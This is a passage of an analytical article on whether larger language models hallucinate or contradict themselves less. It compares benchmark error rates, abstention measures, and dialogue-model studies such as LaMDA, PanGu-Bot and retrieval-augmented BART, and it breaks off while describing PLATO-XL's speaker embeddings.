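Accuracy rose with each increase in model size on every set of questions. Because the models shared a design and training method, this is good evidence that larger models can recall more facts. But the gains were uneven, with a fifty-fold increase in parameters adding 21 points on TriviaQA and fewer than 7 on Natural Questions.

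The last row shows the largest model's scores after further training to fill in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences. On TriviaQA, this training added 10.4 points, while nearly quadrupling the model's size, from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters, added 6.7. On each of the other two sets, the extra training and the increase in size added the same amount.

Automatic marking also understated what the models knew. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers to Natural Questions that the marking program had counted as wrong, and only 93 were clearly wrong. Of the rest, 20 were correct but worded differently, 20 were correct but missing from the answer key, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without more context. Correcting for this raised accuracy from roughly 35% to 57.8%.

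But accuracy on fact questions doesn't measure how often a chatbot makes false statements in conversation. T5 had learned to answer every question, and the researchers noted that it "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". Accuracy also treats wrong answers and abstentions the same, and it doesn't show how often a chatbot brings up facts in conversation, which PLATO-XL seldom did.

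### Three error rates from the same answers

Once a model can abstain, "how often does it hallucinate?" has at least three reasonable answers. Suppose it gets c questions right and w wrong, and abstains on a:

overall error rate = w / (c + w + a)

error rate when answering = w / (c + w)

failure-to-abstain rate = w / (w + a)

The overall error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The error rate when answering leaves out abstentions, so a user can judge from it how far to trust an answer. The failure-to-abstain rate leaves out correct answers and is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining.

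Now suppose a small model and a large one each answer the same 100 questions.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 | 40 |
| Abstained | 50 | 10 |
| Overall error rate | 30% | 40% |
| Error rate when answering | 60% | 44% |
| Failure-to-abstain rate | 37.5% | 80% |

The large model answers more questions correctly than the small one, and a larger share of the answers it gives are right. It also gives ten more false answers, and it abstains on only a fifth of the questions it fails to get right. A developer could use these results to claim that scale reduces hallucination by a quarter, or a critic to claim that scale more than doubles it.

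The failure-to-abstain rate can rise even when a model makes no additional errors. If the small model learned the answers to 20 of the questions on which it had abstained, it would have 40 right, 30 wrong and 30 abstentions, and its failure-to-abstain rate would rise from 37.5% to 50%. The rate is therefore useful for judging whether a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer, but it is a poor measure of how many falsehoods people will read.

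Baidu's hallucination score for PLATO-XL is closest to an overall error rate, but it covers messages instead of questions. T5 never abstained, so its overall error rate was the same as its error rate when answering, and its failure-to-abstain rate was 100% at every size.

Benchmarks differ in which of these rates they call hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025) uses the error rate when answering. It also reports the share of questions that a model declined and the share it got right, from which a reader can calculate the other two rates. Its grader, a language model, judged abstention correctly 96.67% of the time and correctness 95.56% of the time, so a gap of a point or two between models may not be meaningful.

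### Questions that invite a popular mistake

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that larger models are less truthful. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. In the paper's example, the answer from the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was only that you smash a mirror. The answer from the largest, with 175 billion, was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

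Within each model family, larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best score was 58%, from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthful answers. A person who could use the internet scored 94%.

An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false statement, so "No comment" qualified. Some of the small models' advantage therefore came from uninformative answers. Lin and colleagues found that the larger models gave more informative answers, but even in the best GPT-3 result, only 21% of answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

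Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where they could not answer "No comment", so evasion cannot be the whole explanation. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 12% less truthful on this version than a model with 125 million parameters, although no model did significantly better than random guessing. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at imitating their training text, including its myths. Pre-training rewards this imitation even when the text is false.

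The choice of questions also made the largest GPT-3 look worse than it would on a random sample of misconceptions. The researchers selected 437 of the 817 questions by testing candidates on that model and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. This selection does not directly explain the similar decline in other model families, though related models may share weaknesses. On ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, larger models did better, as with T5.

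Later models weakened the case for a general law. Lin and colleagues added results for newer systems, including WebGPT, which could search the web, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback. They credited the improvements to these methods, though the systems still performed far below humans. *Inverse Scaling*, which collected other tasks on which larger models did worse, notes that its tasks helped reveal U-shaped trends, in which performance falls as models grow and then recovers. The original TruthfulQA result therefore describes models that learned mainly by imitating web text, on questions chosen to expose that weakness. It is still relevant to PLATO-XL, which learned from social media comments and had no later training to correct the myths in them.

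### When larger models stop avoiding questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found the opposite of the "No comment" problem in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families and classified about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Some questions tested knowledge, such as which city is the largest within 98 kilometers of Altea. Others asked the models to add numbers, solve anagrams, answer science questions or change a piece of text.

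Models trained with more computation gave more correct answers but no fewer incorrect ones. Among models without instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests), the share of incorrect answers rose considerably with scale. Correct and incorrect answers both replaced avoided questions, so the failure-to-abstain rate rose too. Instruction-tuned models avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers than untuned ones. The tuned and untuned versions of BLOOM and Llama 2 shared the same pre-training, so size and pre-training data cannot explain the difference between them.

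The newer models also remained unreliable on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, so a plausible error can do more harm than an obvious failure to answer.

The smaller models' avoidance does not necessarily indicate caution, though, because "avoidant" covered any output that was not an answer, including irrelevant continuations of the text. An untuned model that responds to a geography question with another geography question avoids an error only because it failed at the task. Zhou and colleagues found that tuned models avoided fewer questions overall but more often did so by indicating that they did not know, which is a better kind of avoidance. The researchers also plotted scale as training computation, which combines the number of parameters with the amount of text, so their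 trends do not isolate model size.

In a later collection of examples, Zhou and colleagues showed similar failures in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The examples show that newer models could still answer when they should have abstained, but they don't measure how often this happened.

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 10,923 prompts across nine tasks. Six tasks called for an answer, such as a short biography, and three called for a refusal. One prompt that called for a refusal asked about a supposedly famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The researchers split most of the responses into small claims or items that a program could check.

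The Llama models allow comparisons within a family. In this table, the middle columns cover biographies, and the last column averages the three tasks in which the model should refuse.

| Model | Biographies attempted | Unsupported claims in those biographies | Requests answered that called for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 95% | 51% | 44% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 100% | 51% | 67% |
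| Llama 2, 70 billion | 65% | 34% | 54% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 87% | 45% | 45% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 98% | 35% | 43% |

The largest Llama 2 made far fewer unsupported claims, but it declined more than a third of the biographies. If it declined mostly for obscure people, the drop from 51% to 34% is partly due to easier subjects. Llama 3 provides clearer evidence that size helped, because the larger model attempted more biographies and still made fewer errors in them. Neither family improved steadily at refusing as the models got larger.

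Larger models did not do better on every task that called for an answer, either. Ravichander and colleagues report that larger Llama models hallucinated less on four of these six tasks. But averaged over all six, the Llama 2 hallucination rates were 35%, 34% and 36% from smallest to largest. The largest got 84% of the yes-or-no questions wrong, compared with 57% for the smallest. That task is a doubtful measure of knowledge, because the correct answer was always "yes" for one type of question and always "no" for the other two, so a model's preference for one word could change its score substantially.

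The researchers also looked for the causes of some errors. When Llama models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the correct answer was often in C4, a large collection of web text which they used as a stand-in for the models' training data. A fact's presence in the training text was evidently not enough for the models to learn it, which fits the earlier finding that models need many exposures to learn a rare fact.

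### Accuracy follows size, abstention does not

The clearest modern comparison comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It contains 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

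Jackson and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for what the example above called the failure-to-abstain rate, with partly correct answers added to the denominator. They also report an index:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

This matches the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the confidence threshold set at 0.5.

Among models with public parameter counts, larger ones were clearly more accurate, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. They recalled more facts but were not reliably better at judging when to abstain. Size alone did not predict the index, and two NVIDIA models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, scored better on it than others of similar or larger size. These results are the most direct evidence from question tests on Baidu's claim about scale.

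The benchmark's results for commercial models show how much the choice of measure matters. Accuracy and the failure-to-abstain rate in this table come from the published scores, except the rate for Claude 4.1 Opus, which is calculated from its index. The other two columns are calculated from these figures and are approximate. They count partly correct answers as abstentions, which makes the error rate when answering slightly too high.

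| Model | Accuracy | Overall error rate | Error rate when answering | Failure-to-abstain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |

Haiku is the cheaper of the two Claude models and probably the smaller, although Anthropic does not disclose their sizes. From Haiku to Opus, all three error rates move in the same directions as in the invented example. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. A difference in knowledge cannot explain that gap, which must come mostly from how readily the models answer.

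Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index, so a program that always abstained would have ranked fourth. The low scores partly reflect the questions, which the researchers chose to be difficult for leading models. They also used GPT-5 to write and filter the questions, which could have helped or hurt OpenAI's models.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which appeared soon afterward, beat Grok 4's accuracy by 14 points and scored 13 on the index, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Those figures imply that it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly, almost the same as Grok 4. Its error rate when answering was about 43%, compared with 50% for Grok 4. But its failure-to-abstain rate, which the benchmark calls hallucination, was much worse than Grok 4's, at well over 80%.

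### More answers from OpenAI's o3

OpenAI found a similar pattern among its own models. Its system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, a document describing the models' tests and risks, includes results from PersonQA, a test of publicly known facts about people (OpenAI, 2025). The card gives accuracy and a hallucination rate but does not specify exactly what the rate is a share of. The table is based on the assumptions that it is a share of all questions and that every remaining response was an abstention.

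| PersonQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate when answering | Failure-to-abstain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |

OpenAI's o3 gave more right answers than the older o1, but also about twice as many wrong ones. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and said the cause needed more research. Answering more often explains only part of the increase, because o3 was also wrong in a larger share of the answers it gave. The evidence for this is stronger if the published rate is already a share of attempted answers, since the rates would then be 33% for o3 and 16% for o1.

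The smaller o4-mini gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than o3, which OpenAI expected because smaller models have less world knowledge. However, its failure-to-abstain rate was slightly lower. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20% right and had a hallucination rate of 79%, compared with 49% and 51% for o3. o1 was much closer to o3, with 47% right and a hallucination rate of 44%.

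These results support a limited link between size and factual recall. A model can be more accurate than its predecessor and still state more falsehoods, so a developer's training choices can outweigh any effect of size.

### Results from 2026

Models released in 2026 recall more, but they still differ in how readily they answer. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy and the highest overall index score on AA-Omniscience, but ranked only 15th on the benchmark's measure of avoiding hallucination.

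The lowest hallucination rate listed by Artificial Analysis is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters. To score that low, a model must abstain on nearly every question it cannot answer. The next lowest rates belong to two models called G9v3. The version with 3 billion parameters scored 12%, and the other, whose name indicates 39 billion in total, scored 13%. If scale by itself reduced this kind of error, the much larger version should have scored lower.

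Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without search. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score (correct minus incorrect) was slightly lower. Greater knowledge brought a clearer gain on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's set of difficult questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's published results, gives Claude Mythos Preview 60.1% correct and 12.9% unsure, compared with 41% correct for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was therefore wrong on 27% of all questions and on 31% of those it answered. It abstained on only about a third of the questions it did not get right.

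None of the comparisons between commercial models can isolate the effect of size, because developers rarely publish parameter counts. For example, the data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not give one. Grok 4 is an exception. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its benchmark, it cited Elon Musk's statement that the model has 3 trillion parameters and suggested that this might explain its high accuracy. For most other leading models, researchers can only use general capability or price as a substitute for size, and both also depend on training data, reinforcement learning and the developer's costs. Estimates of undisclosed sizes, like those in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cannot be used to test whether larger models recall more, because the estimates are based on that assumption.

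Capability is an unreliable substitute for size. Jackson and colleagues found that several models that scored high on general intelligence did poorly on their index, while the older Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, did better than some more capable successors. Developers can also improve factual behavior from one generation to the next without disclosing any change in size. Anthropic, for example, describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the cheaper Claude Opus 5 was more prone to hallucination than Fable 5. If Opus 5 is smaller, that would be consistent with larger models hallucinating less, but its lower price does not prove that it is smaller.

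High error rates on these benchmarks are also a poor guide to how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 was wrong in about 56% of the answers it gave. On prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, only about 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect, according to Aigazine's report on OpenAI's tests. The figure for the later GPT-5.2 Thinking was 0.8%. Most claims in an everyday reply are much easier to get right than questions written to be hard for leading models. But a long reply contains many claims, so even a small error rate per claim can affect a noticeable share of replies. In the same tests, 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses and 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's contained at least one major error.

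## The same dialogue model built at several sizes

If a dialogue model is trained at several sizes with everything else the same, cleaner data or better fine-tuning can't explain a fall in errors. Baidu did not do this with PLATO-XL, but Huawei and Google came close with their own dialogue models.

### What can still differ between sizes

A larger version trained on the same text as a smaller one uses more computation, and equalizing the computation would mean training the larger one on less text. Developers may also train their largest version for longer, and the same fine-tuning examples may help one size more than another.

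The decoding method, which turns a model's probabilities into a reply, also affects how often the model contradicts itself. While developing EVA2.0, Gu and colleagues tried seven decoding methods on the same trained model. Human annotators rated between 92% and 100% of the replies as free of contradictions, depending on the method. The lowest score came from forcing each reply to reach a minimum length. A comparison of model sizes should therefore use the same decoding method for every model.

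### PanGu-Bot at two sizes

Huawei's PanGu-Bot comes closest to a controlled test of scale. Mi and colleagues built versions with 350 million and 2.6 billion parameters by further training PanGu-α text models of those sizes on Chinese dialogues. Both versions trained on the same data for 100,000 steps of 262,144 tokens, so each processed about 26 billion tokens, or 20 passes through the data. The larger version took about 176 GPU-days to train and the smaller about 40. Any difference in how Huawei had trained the two PanGu-α models would also affect the results.

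Each version then chatted with itself and with people, and both used the same decoding method. For the self-chats, three annotators judged the first six messages of 50 conversations. For the live chats, participants held 80 conversations with each version and scored at least five replies in each conversation.

| Measure | 350 million | 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, self-chat | 0.104 | 0.101 |
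| Hallucination, live chat | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| Sensible replies, self-chat | 0.903 | 0.910 |
| Sensible replies, live chat | 0.926 | 0.922 |
| Specific replies, self-chat | 0.671 | 0.692 |
| Specific replies, live chat | 0.650 | 0.730 |

The difference in hallucination is about one message out of 300 in self-chat and two out of 400 in live chat, so it could easily be due to chance. Size also seems to have made little difference to contradictions. The two versions were about equally sensible, and a reply had to be consistent with the context to count as sensible. But the sensibleness score also covers fluency and relevance, so it could hide a small change in self-contradiction.

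The larger version gave more specific replies in live chat, which was the clearest difference between the sizes. Specific replies give a chatbot more chances to be wrong, so the extra parameters may have let it be more specific without making more errors. However, a specific reply may not contain a checkable fact.

### Why a small chatbot did better than Baidu's on factual questions

Both versions of PanGu-Bot got 73.8% of Huawei's general-knowledge questions right, compared with 23.8% for Baidu's PLATO. The questions were simple, such as which river is the longest in China and what frog larvae are called. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/84, which suggests there were 84 questions. Each PanGu-Bot would then have answered 62 correctly and PLATO 20. With so few questions, a real difference of several points between the two PanGu-Bots could go unnoticed, but the gap between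 them and PLATO is much too large to be due to chance.

This is still not a fair test of PLATO-XL. Mi and colleagues did not state which version of PLATO answered through the public account, and they could not control its settings. The service also blocked some topics. If the answers came from the 11-billion-parameter model, a chatbot with about a thirtieth of its parameters answered three times as many questions correctly.

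EVA2.0 is a cleaner comparison because Huawei could run it directly. It has slightly more parameters than the larger PanGu-Bot but answered only 11.9% of the questions correctly. Mi and colleagues attribute such low scores to training text that was mainly small talk. Nearly half of PanGu-Bot's training dialogues were questions with answers, some at school level, and both versions were built from PanGu-α models already trained on ordinary text.

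PanGu-α's own scores help to separate these two advantages. With the best prompts the researchers found, it got 41.7% right at 350 million parameters and 48.9% at 2.6 billion. Further training on the dialogues raised the smaller model's score by 32 points and the larger model's by 25, which eliminated the gap between them. The choice of training text therefore changed the scores far more than a sevenfold increase in size did. Mi and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer data helped the models use knowledge they already had. It may also have taught them some of the answers, since both the test questions and much of the training data came from public websites.

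### A much larger successor

In *PanGu-Σ*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a later Huawei model with 1.085 trillion parameters, divided into parts for different kinds of text. The part they used for dialogue has about 38 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the smaller PanGu-Bot. They fine-tuned it on about 51.5 million dialogues, the same number as PanGu-Bot, and compared it with both PanGu-Bot models.

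| Measure | PanGu-Bot, 350 million | PanGu-Bot, 2.6 billion | PanGu-Σ, about 38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, self-chat | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Hallucination, chats on set topics | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 73.8% | 73.8% | 77.4% |

PanGu-Σ did best on all three measures, but the improvements were small. It probably answered three more factual questions correctly than PanGu-Bot. In self-chat, PanGu-Σ scored 0.090 and the 2.6-billion-parameter PanGu-Bot scored 0.093. That difference is smaller than the change in PanGu-Bot's own score, which was 0.101 in the earlier study.

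PanGu-Σ also differs from PanGu-Bot in more than size. Huawei trained the full model on another 329 billion tokens, and only some of its parameters process any given token. The extra text should have helped PanGu-Σ, so its small lead is weak evidence that size has a large effect on these tests. Simple questions may also be a poor way to detect such an effect, because even a small model can probably store most schoolbook facts, while extra capacity should matter more for obscure ones.

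### LaMDA and claims that readers can check

Google's LaMDA provides the strongest evidence that larger dialogue models make better-supported statements. Google trained versions with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. Half the training data was dialogue from public forums, and the rest included Wikipedia, other web pages and code. To measure factual support, Google had each version reply to 784 turns from existing conversations, and three crowdworkers judged each reply.

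*LaMDA* reports two scores based on the number of replies whose claims about the world a known source supports:

groundedness = supported replies / replies that make claims about the world

informativeness = supported replies / all replies

Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that make such claims, a figure that Baidu's 2021 ratings don't include. For the smallest model before fine-tuning, the share is 0.292 / 0.45, or about 65%. The last two columns of the table use this calculation.

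| Version | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies with claims | Replies with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, pre-training only | 45.0% | 29.2% | 65% | 36% |
| 8 billion, pre-training only | 47.1% | 29.5% | 63% | 33% |
| 137 billion, pre-training only | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71% | 30% |
| 137 billion, fine-tuned without search | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74% | 24% |
| 2 billion, fine-tuned with search | 53.0% | 41.8% | 79% | 37% |
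| 8 billion, fine-tuned with search | 64.6% | 50.2% | 78% | 28% |
| 137 billion, fine-tuned with search | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85% | 23% |

Among the versions with only pre-training, the largest made factual claims more often than the smallest, and sources supported a larger share of its claims. Its improvement therefore did not come from avoiding factual claims. We would expect this pattern if larger models absorb more knowledge, though an unsupported claim is not always false.

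But most of that improvement came between 8 billion and 137 billion parameters, and the largest version also trained on about six times as much text as either of the others. Google trained it for 3 million steps and the two smaller versions for about 500,000 each. The 2-billion and 8-billion versions trained on almost the same amount of text, and groundedness rose by only 2 points between them, which could be chance. It rose another 11 points at 137 billion, but the scores can't separate the effect of the extra parameters from that of the extra text.

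The abstract and the results section describe this effect differently. According to the abstract, scaling alone improves quality but "shows less improvements on safety and factual grounding". According to the results section, scaling alone improves groundedness and informativeness, perhaps because larger models can memorize more uncommon knowledge. The scores fit the results section better, since groundedness rose by 13 points from the smallest to the largest version, while the three measures of quality rose by only 3 to 5. The introduction partly reconciles the two accounts by noting that groundedness remained far below human performance.

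### How fine-tuning and search changed LaMDA

Fine-tuning raised the largest LaMDA's groundedness by 10 points even before the model could search. In this stage of fine-tuning, the model learned to rate its candidate replies for safety and quality, discard unsafe ones and choose the best of the rest. It also trained on 800,000 conversation turns that had passed the same checks.

The second stage taught the model to draft a reply, look up the claims and revise the draft. In one example, the model first wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although his career was almost over before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, it replaced this with a sourced statement that she had practiced Japanese flower arrangement. Adding search raised groundedness by another 5 points and let the model make claims in more of its replies.

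The 8-billion-parameter version with both stages had higher groundedness than the 137-billion-parameter version with neither. But size still mattered after fine-tuning. With search available, going from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters added nearly 12 points, compared with 2 points before fine-tuning. The larger model may have been better at writing queries or using the results.

*LaMDA* scores self-contradiction only as part of "sensibleness", which requires a reply to make sense and not contradict anything said earlier. Without fine-tuning, the sensibleness score rose from 76.6% at 2 billion parameters to 80.2% at 137 billion. Fine-tuning with search raised the smallest model's score to 81.8% and the largest model's to 92.3%. The test conversations had at most three turns, so there was little earlier material to contradict. The results are therefore stronger evidence that fine-tuning made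 replies more sensible than that it made a chatbot consistent over a long conversation.

### Cleaner text and a different starting point

Gu and colleagues built EVA2.0 in three sizes, with 300 million, 970 million and 2.8 billion parameters, but compared them only by automatic scores. Word overlap with human replies in multi-turn chats rose with model size, from 16.6 to 17.2 to 17.8. This shows a small benefit from size, but word overlap doesn't measure factual errors or self-contradiction.

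Human evaluators compared the 2.8-billion-parameter version with the original EVA, which was the same size but trained on lower-quality text. The share of consistent replies rose from 96% to 100%, and the average consistency score in self-chats rose from 1.82 to 1.89. Cleaner text may have helped, but the researchers had also changed the model's design and decoding method. CDial-GPT, with only 95 million parameters, also gave consistent replies 100% of the time. Such high scores leave little room to detect any benefit from size.

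The starting point for training had a much clearer effect on factual knowledge. Gu and colleagues trained one version from scratch on dialogue and another from CPM, a Chinese model already trained on long documents. The version trained from scratch answered 16% of 50 factual questions correctly, compared with 50% for the CPM version. But fewer of the CPM version's replies were specific (62%, compared with 70%), and slightly fewer were sensible. The team wanted a chatbot for small talk, so it trained EVA2.0 from scratch despite the lower factual accuracy.

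### Letting a chatbot look up facts

Retrieval produced the largest drop in factual errors in these studies. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, worked with BART, a 400-million-parameter text model. They fine-tuned it on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one crowdworker could consult Wikipedia. The retrieval system represents the conversation and each Wikipedia passage as vectors, then picks the passages with the highest scores:

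score = q(conversation) · d(passage)

Here q and d are the parts of the system that produce the vectors, and the dot product measures how well the two vectors match. BART then receives the conversation and the chosen passages. Researchers from the same lab judged 100 replies from each version, all on topics that did not appear in the training conversations.

| Version | Passages | Replies with false information | Replies with correct knowledge | Consistent replies |
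|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 81.8% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 80.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 87.6% |

The versions combine passages differently. RAG-Sequence considers each passage separately for the whole reply, RAG-Token can draw on a different passage for each token, and FiD-RAG uses all the passages together. In every version, retrieval reduced false information and increased correct knowledge, so the model did not become more accurate by stating fewer facts. For example, BART alone wrote that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, it gave the correct year, 1977.

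More passages made the results worse, perhaps because the model mixed up facts from different sources. The judges could also see the retrieved passage that best matched each reply, which may have made correct statements easier to confirm. But that is unlikely to explain a drop of at least 46 points.

Shuster and colleagues also compared several sizes of BlenderBot with retrieval turned on. As the number of parameters rose from 90 million to 400 million and then to about 3 billion, the model became better at predicting human replies. However, Knowledge F1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the Wikipedia text that the crowdworkers had used, fell from 23.9 to 23.2 and then to 20.2. The researchers suggest that the largest model relied more on its fluency than on the passages. The two sizes of T5 they tested scored about the same as each other. Because Knowledge F1 doesn't measure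 truth, these results don't contradict LaMDA's higher groundedness, but they suggest that a larger model won't always make better use of the text it retrieves.

### Comparing chatbots of about 3 billion parameters

Later work at Facebook compared chatbots with and without search at nearly the same size. *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022) introduced SeeKeR, which uses one model to write a search query, copy the relevant part of the results and then write a reply. Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each chatbot and judged about 800 replies.

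| Chatbot | Factually incorrect | Knowledgeable | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1, no search | 9.1% | 36.2% | 75.5% |
| BlenderBot 2, with search | 4.2% | 27.9% | 65.1% |
| SeeKeR, with search | 3.9% | 46.5% | 78.5% |

BlenderBot 2 made fewer than half as many factual errors as BlenderBot 1, but it also gave fewer knowledgeable replies and was less consistent. It may have made fewer errors partly because it stated fewer facts. SeeKeR made slightly fewer errors than BlenderBot 2 and gave many more knowledgeable replies, so how a chatbot uses search results matters as well as whether it can search.

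The training text also made a difference. The researchers rebuilt BlenderBot 1 on a model that had learned from ordinary text as well as Reddit comments. Its ratings stayed about the same, except that it made fewer factual errors. The new model's design also differed slightly, but the result agrees with the tests of PanGu-Bot and EVA2.0, in which models that had learned from ordinary text answered more factual questions correctly.

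Meta (formerly Facebook) later built a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, described in *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Crowdworkers rated 64.8% of its replies as good, compared with 56.7% for a 3-billion-parameter SeeKeR trained on similar feedback. The two had different starting models, so the gap cannot be attributed to size alone, and a "good" reply is not necessarily factual or consistent. Size was also not enough to produce good replies, since OPT, another 175-billion-parameter model, scored 43.0% when given only a few examples, below the original SeeKeR's 49.3%.

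### Unsupported statements in the training conversations

Fine-tuning on human conversations does not necessarily teach a chatbot to keep to its sources, because the people in those conversations often didn't keep to theirs. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, examined three collections of conversations in which crowdworkers had a passage of text to discuss. Two linguists checked 200 replies from each collection and found unsupported content in more than 60%. When trained crowdworkers checked 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, the figure was 74.4%.

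Dziri and colleagues counted anything the passage did not support, including opinions, personal stories and true facts the speaker knew from elsewhere, so these rates do not measure factual error. Subjective remarks made up just over half of the unsupported content in Wizard of Wikipedia. Such remarks are normal in conversation, but a chatbot that learns to make them will also claim experiences it has never had.

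The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each collection and checked 200 replies from each. The table gives the percentage of replies with unsupported content.

| Collection | People | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 and DoHA, a model designed to use supplied documents, added unsupported content more often than people did. The team concluded that models learn to add such content more easily than they learn to keep to a passage. CTRL, which uses special tokens to steer replies toward the passage, did much better on Wizard of Wikipedia. But 42% of its replies there were "uncooperative", compared with 8.5% of people's. Most of these copied large parts of the passage without fitting them into the conversation.

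The study shows that a model can closely imitate its training conversations and still make unsupported statements. It did not vary model size, so it can't show whether larger models learn to make such statements more readily.

### Changes in size and changes in method

The first seven rows of the table compare different sizes, and the last five compare different methods or training text at about the same size.

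| Study | Parameters | What changed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues | 350 million to 2.6 billion | Size | Hallucination, live chat | 0.037 to 0.032 |
| Mi and colleagues | 350 million to 2.6 billion | Size | Factual questions correct | 73.8% at both sizes |
| Ren and colleagues | 2.6 billion to about 38 billion | Size, text and design | Hallucination, self-chat | 0.093 to 0.090 |
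| *LaMDA* | 2 billion to 8 billion | Size | Groundedness before fine-tuning | 45.0% to 47.1% |
| *LaMDA* | 8 billion to 137 billion | Size and about six times as much text | Groundedness before fine-tuning | 47.1% to 57.9% |
| Gu and colleagues | 300 million to 2.8 billion | Size | Word overlap with human replies | 16.6 to 17.8 |
| Shuster and colleagues, 2021 | 90 million to about 3 billion | Size, with retrieval at every size | Knowledge F1 | 23.9 to 20.2 |
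| Mi and colleagues | 350 million | Added training on dialogue and questions | Factual questions correct | 41.7% to 73.8% |
| *LaMDA* | 137 billion | Added fine-tuning and search | Groundedness | 57.9% to 73.2% |
| Gu and colleagues | 2.8 billion | Cleaner text, design and decoding | Consistent replies | 96% to 100% |
| Shuster and colleagues, 2021 | 400 million | Added retrieval | Replies with false information | 68.2% to between 7.9% and 21.5% |
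| Shuster and colleagues, 2022 | About 3 billion | Added search and ordinary training text | Factually incorrect replies | 9.1% to 3.9% |

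## Experiments that tell a model who is speaking

The other half of Baidu's claim is that PLATO-XL contradicted itself less because its training data marked who wrote each message. Testing this requires ablations of speaker information, which comparisons of size and search do not provide.

### From a comment thread to labeled examples

Bao and colleagues turn each path down a comment tree into a training example. The model learns to predict the last message on the path, using the messages above it as context.

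The model represents each token as a vector of 3,072 numbers, which is the sum of four learned vectors:

input = token + position + type + role

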